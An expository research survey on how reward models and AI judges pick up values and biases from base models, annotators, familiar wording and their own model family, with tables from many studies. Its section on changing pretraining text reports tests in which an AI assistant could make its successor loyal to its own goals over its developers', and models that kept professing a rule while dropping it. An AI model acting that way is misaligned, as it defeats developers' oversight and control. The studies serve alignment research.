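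In a standard illustration, every husky in a network's training photos stands on snow, so the network may learn that a photo with a white lower half shows a husky. A person would find that rule absurd even without knowing what a husky looks like.

Christiano's remedy, in a second post, is to write the background assumptions down as a text, Z, and let people judge it. People estimate how plausible Z is, and which label y they would expect for a case x if Z were true. The developer then searches for the text that maximises

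ln Prior(Z) + Σ ln P(y | x, Z).

Suppose people give "huskies are large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs" a prior probability of 1 in 10, and the snow rule 1 in a million. The description gives each correct label a probability of 0.97, and the snow rule gives it 0.99. With 100 photos, the description scores −5.3 and the snow rule −14.8, so the description wins although it fits the photos less well. Beyond about 560 photos, the snow rule would win. A sensible prior can delay this, but can't prevent it if misleading data keeps accumulating.

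Finally, people use the winning text to label a random sample of the new cases, and a network learns to imitate them on the rest. The network only has to label cases like those in the sample, while people take the risky step from huskies on snow to huskies on grass.

For the judge of advice, one candidate text might define good advice as whatever sounds sympathetic. That text could fit all 500 labels, but a person reading it would still see what is wrong with it. This is an advantage over labelling replies one at a time. However, the estimate of Prior(Z) is also a rater's verdict, so the method captures considered judgment only if people think harder about principles than about cases. The method also differs from a constitution, where a model decides what each principle implies.

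The practical difficulties are severe. To compete with an ordinary network, Z would have to hold roughly what the network learns from the data. That might fill a library, so people could read only small pieces of it. Christiano at first imagined a second model that would produce the text on request, but later thought Z would have to reflect the structure of the network itself. Geoffrey Irving, who developed the idea further, thought Z would probably be the network's weights, which nobody can read as prose. Beth Barnes, who also worked on it, said they had nothing in mind that "actually seems like it would work".

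### What the question's wording can settle

A developer might hope that the wording of a question will determine whether the verdict reports majority opinion or what is good. "Would most people say this is good advice?" seems to ask for the first, and "Is this good advice?" for the second.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) examines the same issue for human annotators, who might be extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence about some fact, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests the first role. "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" suggests evidence about the community's views, while "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" suggests authority. A bare instruction to evaluate whether something is offensive fits all three. The designers' view is thus a fourth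 possible target for a verdict, and "Is this good advice?" doesn't exclude it.

The wording of a question can make a large difference for models not trained as judges. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment using cases in which someone witnesses a crime and could report it. The crimes ranged from minor to critical, and the culprits from strangers to close relatives. Six models answered three questions about each case, with 432 prompts per question.

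| Question | Typical share of "Yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | above 0.9 |
| Do people report it? | about 0.5 |
| Do you report it? | above 0.9 |

When the burglar was the witness's best friend, o3-mini answered that reporting was right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act, but that people wouldn't report, because of loyalty. So the models distinguish what people do from what is right, and by default their own stated decisions follow their view of what is right.

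The developer needs a slightly different distinction, between opinion and considered judgment. The paper treats the first question as a measure of what society approves of. A model that answered it by predicting what people say is right would also score above 0.9, since people commonly say that one should report crimes, even if they then protect their friends. Drawing the distinction would require cases where most people say the wrong thing, and some way to establish that it is wrong.

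The human check in this study is also hard to interpret. Four annotators from the research team judged 80 cases, and their answers correlated strongly with the models' predictions of human behaviour. But the paper describes their task as deciding whether the witness should report the crime, which is closer to a moral judgment than to a prediction of what people would do.

Training on labels can erase the effect of the question's wording. If the same question follows every pair, it carries no information about whether the labels reflect what people approve of or what is good, and the model can learn to answer "Is this good advice?" by predicting the annotators' approval. Webson and Pavlick's models likewise learned a task as fast from a template with an irrelevant sentence as from one with a relevant instruction. A developer could make the wording matter by training on both questions, using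 poll results as labels for what people say and carefully discussed verdicts as labels for what is good, and by including pairs where the two disagree. The carefully discussed verdicts would be expensive, but she might need fewer than 500.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Language models predict majority opinion well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in Americans' collective judgments of everyday behaviour, and GPT-5's for 91%. Nearly every individual did worse. This supports Wentworth's claim that a model learns about human values through prediction, but it equally supports his commenter's point that the model will have an excellent concept of what people say.

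Later training seems to affect which kind of knowledge a model expresses. Cosmos Institute cites a study of strategic games in which base models predicted people's actual choices better than their post-trained versions, by nearly 10 to 1, when the games had many rounds. The post-trained models did better in one-shot games, where people follow theory more closely. In the reporting experiment, the gap between "should" and "would" also varied with the type of post-training and model size.

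A model's stated verdict may not match its behaviour. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) points out that a model can call an action wrong when judging it as an observer, then take that action itself. In the models it examines, a broad understanding of morality forms in pretraining, but the decision to refuse a request uses only a narrow part of that understanding, which concerns harm. The same mismatch could exist in the reporting experiment, since "Do you report it?" only elicits a statement of intent.

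People and models may reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the reasons that people and models select for their moral judgments. On questions about duties, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). On questions about what someone deserves, people and openly available models were closer, with 52.0% and 49.5% choosing "deserved". These reasons matter because they determine the verdicts in new cases. The dying man's daughter has promised him nothing, so someone who rejects a lie because it breaks a promise will judge his case differently from someone who rejects it because it is a lie.

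### Whose opinions the verdicts match

What "most people" think also depends on which people are counted. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes criticism of an early model that predicted moral judgments from a collection called the Norm Bank. The collected judgments came from a narrow range of people, yet the model's developers presented it as a possible future source of moral judgment rather than just a summary of its data.

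Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured whose opinions seven reward models match, using 493 questions from American opinion surveys and answers from 60 demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer, and a softmax turned the scores into a distribution to compare with each group's answers. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but ranking the groups by how closely each model matched them gave similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. The rankings agreed most for income groups (0.91) and hardly at all for citizenship (0.05).

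The method may explain some of this, because a reward model that scores all the answers about equally produces a nearly flat distribution, which will resemble whichever group is most divided. These reward models also return a number, so the result doesn't show whose opinions a verdict in words would match. Elle found no evidence that a prompt could steer them towards another group's views. A judge that follows instructions might respond better to such a prompt, as the six models did when the question about reporting changed.

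Averages can hide large differences between subjects. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluates 27 reward models and examines five closely. Leading models preferred text that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but preferred text that confirmed stereotypes about gender and professions. These biases nearly cancelled out when added together. A judge that had learned a general principle against stereotyping shouldn't show this pattern. The pattern would make more sense if the judge had learned which stereotypes people object to most, although the test sentences for each subject may also differ in other ways.

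### When the labels are not preferences

All of this treats annotators' labels as evidence of what they value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the labels often aren't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people give nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, because they have no settled opinion. Others form a preference on the spot, and it shifts with the framing. For example, people choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of 10% mortality.

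Ghafouri and colleagues tested two datasets of human feedback for such inconsistency. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The remaining annotators weren't necessarily right, since consistent people may simply be stricter or more lenient.

This gives a developer a reason to trust the prior more, though Ghafouri and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. An annotator who has never thought about deathbed lies spends a minute on the question, while some of the people whose letters, novels and advice columns are in the pretraining text thought about it for years. When a judge's verdict differs from the annotator's label, it may therefore be closer to what she would think after reflection, much as OpenAI's large models sometimes outperformed the weaker models that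 had labelled their training data.

The argument works best if the annotators' inconsistency is random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it leaned in particular directions, and a human simulator can learn that kind of error. A developer can look for inconsistency by repeating some questions later, rewording them or changing the order of the replies, and can give unstable labels less weight.

Those checks won't catch an annotator who answers consistently but means something different by "helpful". One person takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. If these three people judge the daughter's three replies, their disagreement isn't noise, and neither more labels nor a better prior can resolve it until the developer decides which kind of help she meant.

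## Values carried over from the base model

Even if a developer decides what she means by help and collects labels to match, her choice of base model still affects the values of the finished judge. Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, can disagree on whether love or freedom is the greatest thing ever, apparently because one started from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. Both produce a number through a scalar head, so a developer can't avoid inherited values just by not asking for a verdict in words.

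### Freedom or love

A scalar-head reward model can score any reply, however unlikely, so researchers can score every possible one-token answer to a question. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* with ten leading open reward models of 2 to 27 billion weights, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama. One Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while its Llama-based counterpart scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across the ten models, the choice of base model explained over a quarter of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

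A result based on one question and two memorable answers could be a fluke, so in the 2026 follow-up Christian and colleagues put 54 versions of the question to the same ten models. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small wording changes such as "of all time" for "ever". This time they scored words from two lists that psychologists had already sorted by meaning. One list separates agency words, which concern individual goals (freedom, success, ability), from communion words, which concern relationships (love, family, friendship).

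When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40–0.43), which the paper calls a medium effect. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, whereas a model that simply favored agency words regardless of the question would have ranked them highly both times.

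Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The other list sorts 2,040 words by moral theme. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. These results are weaker evidence of values, because only the difference on care reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher for both prompts, which may just reflect greater familiarity with those words.

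### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited these leanings, the language models they started from should have them too. Christian and colleagues took the 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists that are single tokens in both vocabularies, and measured how probable each was as an answer under Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The same pattern, including the reversal for the worst thing, appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so instruction tuning can't be the sole cause.

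They also wanted to compare the two language models without choosing the words in advance. One way is the log-ratio from response-likelihood rewards, with Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the result. It gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. But the raw ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the token's average probability under the two models. If p is the probability under Gemma and q the probability under Llama, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

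score = ½(p + q)·(ln q − ln p).

The probabilities in this table are made up.

| Answer | Gemma, p | Llama, q | ln q − ln p | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.63 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| A scrap of computer code | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁷ | 11.5 | 0.0000006 |

The scrap of code has the highest raw log-ratio for Llama over Gemma, but the weighting reduces its score to almost zero and puts "Freedom" at the top.

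To check the weighted score, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer the question with one of ten words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". On versions of the question left out of the fine-tuning, the score identified the ten words better than the alternative measures they tried.

In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 shared tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) with Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size. Some of that growth may have come from larger models putting more of their probability on a single answer, since the score is weighted by probability.

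None of this shows which pretraining text is responsible for the leaning. The two companies' pretraining collections may differ in topics, languages or filtering, and Christian and colleagues do not establish how the leaning passes from the text to the reward model.

### How far preference labels correct it

The ten open reward models differ in more ways than their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same preference pairs, with the same settings and the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and used it to score every token in its vocabulary.

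When the two judges were trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the first saved step and narrowed over the next few. The Gemma-based judge raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based judge raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered them for "decision". About a third of the way through training, the rankings settled and the gap stopped closing.

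Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma was smaller with more data, and it took about 100,000 pairs to mitigate it. Training for more steps on the same pairs didn't help, and the choice of dataset mattered little.

That is a lot of labels for such a simple leaning, but probably very few of them had anything to do with it. Most preference pairs compare answers to everyday requests, where freedom and love don't come up. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one pair in 500 is relevant and that each model's prior has the weight of 100 imaginary labels. Then 13,000 pairs include 26 relevant ones, which leaves 100/126 of the original gap, or 79%. With 100,000 pairs, 200 are relevant and a third of the gap remains.

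An exploratory run with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B doesn't fit this account so well. The Qwen-based judge preferred communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap did not narrow during training on Skywork and may even have widened, and it still differed from both other judges with the most training data. In Qwen's hidden representations, communion words may lie close to things that annotators reward for other reasons, such as warmth or politeness. Training on those annotators' labels would then keep raising the scores of communion words.

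A scalar head starts from random weights, so the hidden representations must also be the source of any leaning it inherits from the base model.

A smaller gap between two judges doesn't prove that either is closer to the annotators' views, because Christian and colleagues did not measure what the annotators thought of freedom and love. The gap shows only that at least one of two judges given the same labels has values that the labels didn't supply.

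### Keeping the language head

Developers sometimes preserve a base model's ability to produce text on purpose. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from the concern that training a random head distorts what the network learned in pretraining. They keep the original output layer, the language head, next to the new scalar head. Both use the same hidden representations, and the training loss combines their tasks:

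loss = (1 − α)·loss(ranking) + α·loss(text).

In the simplest version, the text loss raises the probability of the preferred reply. The judge still outputs a number, but this loss also trains its network to keep predicting text well.

With Gemma 2B as the base model, this made the judge more accurate, especially on datasets other than the one the labels came from. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

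| Preference pairs | Judge | Same dataset | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Plain scalar head | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With language head | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Plain scalar head | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | With language head | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

A scalar head on a completely frozen backbone did worst, scoring 63.8% on the same dataset after training on 400,000 pairs. So the network has to change to learn the preferences, but keeping its ability to predict text helps.

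The same protection might preserve the base model's values. Christian and colleagues tested Gemma-based and Llama-based models that Yang's team had published and found a striking gap between agency and communion, even though the models had been trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs. When Christian and colleagues trained their own models with plain scalar heads, only about 100,000 pairs were needed to reduce the gap.

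The language head may not explain why the gap persisted, because the two sets of models also differ in other ways. Yang's published models learned from a different mixture of datasets and then had a second round of ordinary training on Skywork. Christian and colleagues say only that the text loss could conceivably make the bias more persistent, and they call for targeted experiments. The obvious control is a plain scalar head trained on the same 630,000 pairs. Without it, we can't tell whether the text loss preserved the gap or that mixture of data would have left it in place anyway. Yang's models also make up three of the ten in the original comparison, so the result might change the estimate of how strongly ordinary scalar heads inherit values.

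Even that control wouldn't show what happens when a judge answers in words. A clean test would train a scalar head and a verdict-token judge from each of two base models, using the same preference pairs, and compare the gap between the base models in the two formats. No published experiment seems to do this. The closest is Wang and colleagues' comparison of a scalar head and a generative judge trained from the same Llama model on the same labels. But it used only one base model and measured ranking accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, not values.

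Before training on any labels, the gap would probably be larger for a judge that answers in words, since a scalar head's scores are not yet meaningful. The effect of training on 100,000 labeled pairs is harder to predict. A judge that answers in words might keep more of its leaning because training changes it less. It might also be easier to correct, because the developer can state in the question how much weight to give a friend's independence and how much to give his feelings.

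### A prior that counts twice

Developers often start the policy and the judge from the same base model, or from the same family of models. The policy then inherits the base model's leanings directly, and the judge may also reward those leanings. The formula for the optimal policy in RLHF shows how the two effects combine.

With the shared base model as the reference model, the optimal policy is

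π ∝ π_base·exp(r/β),

where β again sets the penalty for diverging from the base model, and ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to one. Suppose the reward is the one the annotators meant, r*, plus a leaning towards whatever the base model finds probable:

r = r* + γ ln π_base.

Substituting this gives

π ∝ π_base^(1 + γ/β)·exp(r*/β).

The 1 in the exponent comes from the penalty, and the γ/β comes from the judge. If γ equals β, the exponent is 2, so the prior counts twice in the policy.

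If annotators consider two answers equally good and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an unbiased judge leaves those probabilities unchanged. With γ/β = 1 they become 0.69 and 0.31, and with γ/β = 3 they become 0.84 and 0.16. As with the response-likelihood reward, a weaker penalty only makes the split more extreme.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured γ for a real judge. The single-word experiments show that reward models and their base models lean the same way, but not that the reward includes a fixed multiple of the log-probability. Real training also stops well short of the optimal policy.

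The part that comes from the penalty is better established. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the policy keeps the reference model's bias even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With the penalty weight β at 1 and two possible answers, each answer's final probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times the share of people who prefer it. If 90% of people prefer an answer but the reference model gives it a probability of 1%, the trained policy gives it only about 8%. Xiao, Li and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority opinion disappears, preference collapse. Christian and colleagues point out that fixing the penalty addresses only half the problem when the reward model is also biased.

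The labels can add a similar term. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators systematically favour familiar text, so r* itself would include some of the log-probability.

A developer could use a judge from another model family. If the policy gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the judge's base model gives them 0.4 and 0.6, then with γ/β = 1 the products are 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.6, and the policy ends up at 50–50. But the judge's leanings offset the policy's only where they happen to be opposite, and some will point the same way.

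Combining several judges relies less on luck, and an older experiment shows how much their pretraining matters. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a small language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each pretrained model. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on new pairs from the training dataset.

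But when one judge picked the best of several replies, judges from the same pretraining run overrated its choice compared with judges from other runs. Two judges from different runs disagreed on the best of 16 replies more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful replies. The gap persisted in larger models. Judges from the same pretraining run therefore share some errors, even when all the judges are trained on the same labels.

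Averaging judges from different runs worked better than averaging judges from the same run, but it did not correct errors that all the judges made. For instance, policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. The judges shared an architecture and a source of pretraining text, so changing the seed could not remove a value that most of the text supports. The difference between Llama and Gemma persists across versions and sizes, so it is more systematic than the effect of a random seed.

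### Telling a friend about a cake

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies a situation much closer to giving advice about a dull novel than one-word answers are. Someone has baked a cake, written a poem or given a presentation, and asks a friend for an opinion. The model is given the number of stars out of five that the friend really thinks it deserves. It then chooses what the friend would say from eight options, made up of four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing".

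They fitted each model's choices to a formula that psychologists had developed for people:

utility = ω_inf·(information) + ω_soc·(kindness) + ω_pre·(impression).

The information term measures how well the words convey the true rating, and the kindness term measures how high a rating the listener will infer from them. The impression term measures how clearly the words signal the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The fitted weights ω show how much each term affects the model's choices.

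The open models in this experiment were policies rather than judges. Murthy and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on one of two preference datasets with one of two methods, for eight combinations in all. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. As expected, the models put more weight on information after training on UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness, and more on kindness after training on a harmlessness dataset. But the difference between Qwen and Llama mostly persisted and seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method.

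The one exception involved another number in the model, which describes the balance between information and kindness that the speaker wants to appear to have. With reinforcement learning from a reward model, all four combinations of base model and dataset converged on about 0.7. With direct preference optimisation, the Qwen models moved almost to 1, which means all information, and the Llama models stayed lower. The reward model was Llama-based, so it might have moved the Qwen models towards Llama's balance. It had also learned from parts of both preference datasets, which could explain the convergence just as well.

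These results support the claim that base models have a lasting influence, but they also show that a word list reveals little about behaviour. On one-word answers, the Qwen-based judge preferred communion words more strongly than any other judge. In the cake scenario, the Qwen policies put more weight on information than the Llama policies and somewhat less on kindness. These findings don't contradict each other, because the models differ in size and training. But a developer who avoided Qwen for fear of flattery might have chosen the less candid base model.

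Christian and colleagues tested two families in depth and a third briefly, and trained only models with 2 or 3 billion weights. The 2025 search found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but such answers are still far shorter than a real reply.

Tests on full sentences have a different weakness, because a reward model can appear to lack a value when the prompt didn't make the question clear. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* asked reward models to choose the more pleasant of two situations, and the best-known benchmark leader it tested was right only 41.7% of the time. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation, that model's accuracy rose to 69.3%. The study includes models from several families, but they also differ in training data and objectives, so it can't isolate the effect of the base model.

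### Changing the pretraining text

If values come from pretraining, a developer might be able to change them at that stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI. It measured how often each model, acting as an AI assistant, chose the worse of two actions. In one scenario, the assistant designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own.

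| Pretraining text | Worse action, topics covered by the added documents | Worse action, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the text but worked better than removing bad examples, possibly because many of the documents describe an AI that considers the bad option and decides against it. The model trained on these good examples chose the worse action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, after both had the same further training and were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Average scores on ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points.

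The test is simple, with two options and no consequences, and the further training was lighter than what companies use. The documents also covered exactly the kind of decision in the test. A developer who cares about honesty between friends would have to know in advance which situations to write about.

Other experiments suggest that values learned from added documents can be lost in later training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) continued pretraining a Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model then scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The documents contained about 27 times as many tokens as the questions and answers, so the format may not explain the difference. The advantage disappeared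 after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used larger models and far more text in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which a dispatcher chooses crews for trading ships, either by a charter of seven rules or by price. A model with about 110 billion weights trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

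In conversation, both versions of the model showed about the same knowledge of the charter and expressed about the same support for it, so a developer who asked them about their values would not have noticed the change.

The documents also had a limited effect on compliance with rules that the later examples never demonstrated. Even when every example followed the charter, none involved two of its seven rules. Training on the documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The improvement was smaller still when the documents only described the two rules without showing anyone applying them.

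So 164 examples overrode what the model had learned from 190 million tokens of synthetic text about shipping, whereas Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate a leaning towards freedom or love. What a model learns from so little text is presumably easier to override than what it learns from trillions of tokens of ordinary text. The relevance of the examples probably matters as well. Each of the 164 showed the model what to do in exactly the kind of conflict the test used, while hardly any preference pairs concern the value of freedom.

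If that is right, a developer who knows how her base model leans might gain more from a few hundred pairs in which candour conflicts with a friend's feelings than from 100,000 more general labels. Baines and colleagues trained policies rather than judges, so someone would still have to test this on a reward model. If a reward model is that sensitive to such pairs, a few careless labels on them could also override a good prior.

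## Preference for familiar wording, own output and certain answer labels

If a judge leans towards freedom or love, a developer can at least write preference pairs about that choice. But text prediction also gives judges preferences unrelated to values. A judge may favour a reply because its wording is familiar, because a similar model wrote it, or because it is labelled "A". In the dull novel example, any of these preferences could lead the judge to choose flattery over honesty, or the reverse, regardless of how the advice would affect the friend.

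### Familiar wording

Familiar wording can raise a reply's score even when the score is the probability that the judge answers "Yes" rather than the probability of the reply itself. The judge's hidden representation may well carry information about how predictable the reply was, and in pretraining text, praise probably follows fluent writing more often than clumsy writing.

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, call the resulting error likelihood bias. For each text y that someone or something wrote in response to an input x, they calculate two numbers:

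likelihood score = ln P(y | x, task description)

unfairness score = judge's grade − human grade

The two grades are first put on a common scale. The bias is the rank correlation, across a dataset, between the judge's error on a text and how probable the text is. It is 0 if the two are unrelated, and it approaches 1 if the judge overrates the most probable texts and underrates the least probable ones.

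GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B acted as judges on two tasks. When they graded sentences that put database entries into English, the bias toward probable wording was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2. When they graded corrections of ungrammatical sentences, it was 0.43 and 0.21. On the first task, both judges were more biased about relevance (0.43 and 0.28) than about fluency (0.26 and 0.20). This makes sense because probable sentences are often more fluent but can still misreport the data.

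OpenAI's interface didn't return the necessary probabilities, so the study used Llama 2's for both judges. GPT-3.5 therefore overrated text to which a different model assigned high probability, which suggests that much the same text is familiar to different language models. The measure has two weaknesses. The log-probability of a text falls with every extra word, so a judge's preference for long or short sentences also affects the correlation. And because human grades are the standard, the measure misses any preference for familiar text that the graders also have, such as the one *Verbalized Sampling* reports in annotators.

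To correct the bias, Ohi and colleagues put eight examples in the prompt, each with its human grade. They chose texts that the judge had found very probable and overrated, or very improbable and underrated. Compared with eight random examples, the chosen ones lowered Llama 2's bias on the first task from 0.17 to 0.02. GPT-3.5's bias fell only from 0.38 to 0.32, though its correlation with human grades rose from 0.48 to 0.58. On the grammar task the changes were small. Choosing the examples this way requires human grades for a whole training set.

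### Answers in an unfamiliar language

If judges favour familiar text, they might also favour answers in languages they have read a lot of. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether familiarity is enough to explain such preferences. They measured it by perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text easy to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average ln π(token)).

Seven judges, instructed to ignore language, chose between a correct and an incorrect exam answer, one in English and the other in one of 14 languages. Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B still nearly always leaned towards English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained for multilingual work, nearly always leaned towards the other language.

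The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. M-Prometheus also favoured an English answer more strongly when the competing answer was in Chinese than when it was also in English, even at the same difference in perplexity. Taking language into account improved predictions of its choices most for languages with little online text, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

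Perplexity may matter somewhat more than these figures suggest. The exam answers didn't match the judges' usual style, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite them and then measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. Any errors in that procedure would weaken the correlation. On the other hand, some judges did little better than chance in Yoruba and Swahili even when both answers were in the same language. Such a judge may rate an answer lower because it processes the language poorly, not because the wording is unfamiliar.

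When both answers were in the same language, the judges' accuracy varied most by language in subjects such as psychology and economics, and least in mathematics and engineering. Advice about honesty between friends is probably closer to psychology.

### When a model's own answer really is better

A model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability, so likelihood bias alone would lead it to favour its own replies. It might also favour them because it recognises its own writing. But a judge that picks its own reply may be right, and a strong model often will be. Researchers therefore have to account for differences in quality before they can explain self-preference.

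Bias is fairly easy to tell from a justified preference on tasks with known answers, because a judge's preference for its own answer counts against it only when that answer is wrong. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, report that one such study, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but that much of that preference reflected better answers.

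When work is open-ended, people can judge its quality themselves. The research group Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) and found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Superior quality can't explain that preference, but the models might prefer AI-written text in general, because a comparison with human work doesn't distinguish a model's own style from the style of AI models as a group.

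### Every judge against every writer

Another design needs neither an answer key nor expert graders. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four model families compare pairs of replies from the same four families, in both orders, for 194 requests, which produced 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own replies, so the study measured preference for replies from another model in the judge's family.

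To measure bias towards a judge's own family, Awuni and colleagues compared how much different judges supported the same family's replies. They did not compare each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, because across the four families that measure followed reply quality almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95). It makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair, but Qwen's replies were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The table gives the support for each family's replies in per cent, and differences in percentage points.

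| Writer | Own family's judge | Average of other judges | Own judge's extra support | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Yi's judge rated its own family's replies about as highly as the others', but the other judges rated Yi's replies much lower. On average, a judge from the same family added 6.7 points. Two people compared a sample of the replies without knowing which model had written them. The effect remained after adjusting for the verdicts they agreed on.

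Familiar wording seems to account for a good part of judges' preference for replies from their own model family. On average, judges gave each token of a same-family reply about twice the probability they gave tokens of other replies. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the coefficient for family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, since replies that are easy to predict may also have qualities the judge values for good reasons. Settling that would require changing how predictable a reply is without changing how good it is. The estimate is also relevant to γ, the weight that a judge gives to its base model's log-probability when a prior counts twice. Probability and approval are correlated in these judges, but the study used an average over the first 400 characters of each reply, which isn't the quantity in that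 formula.

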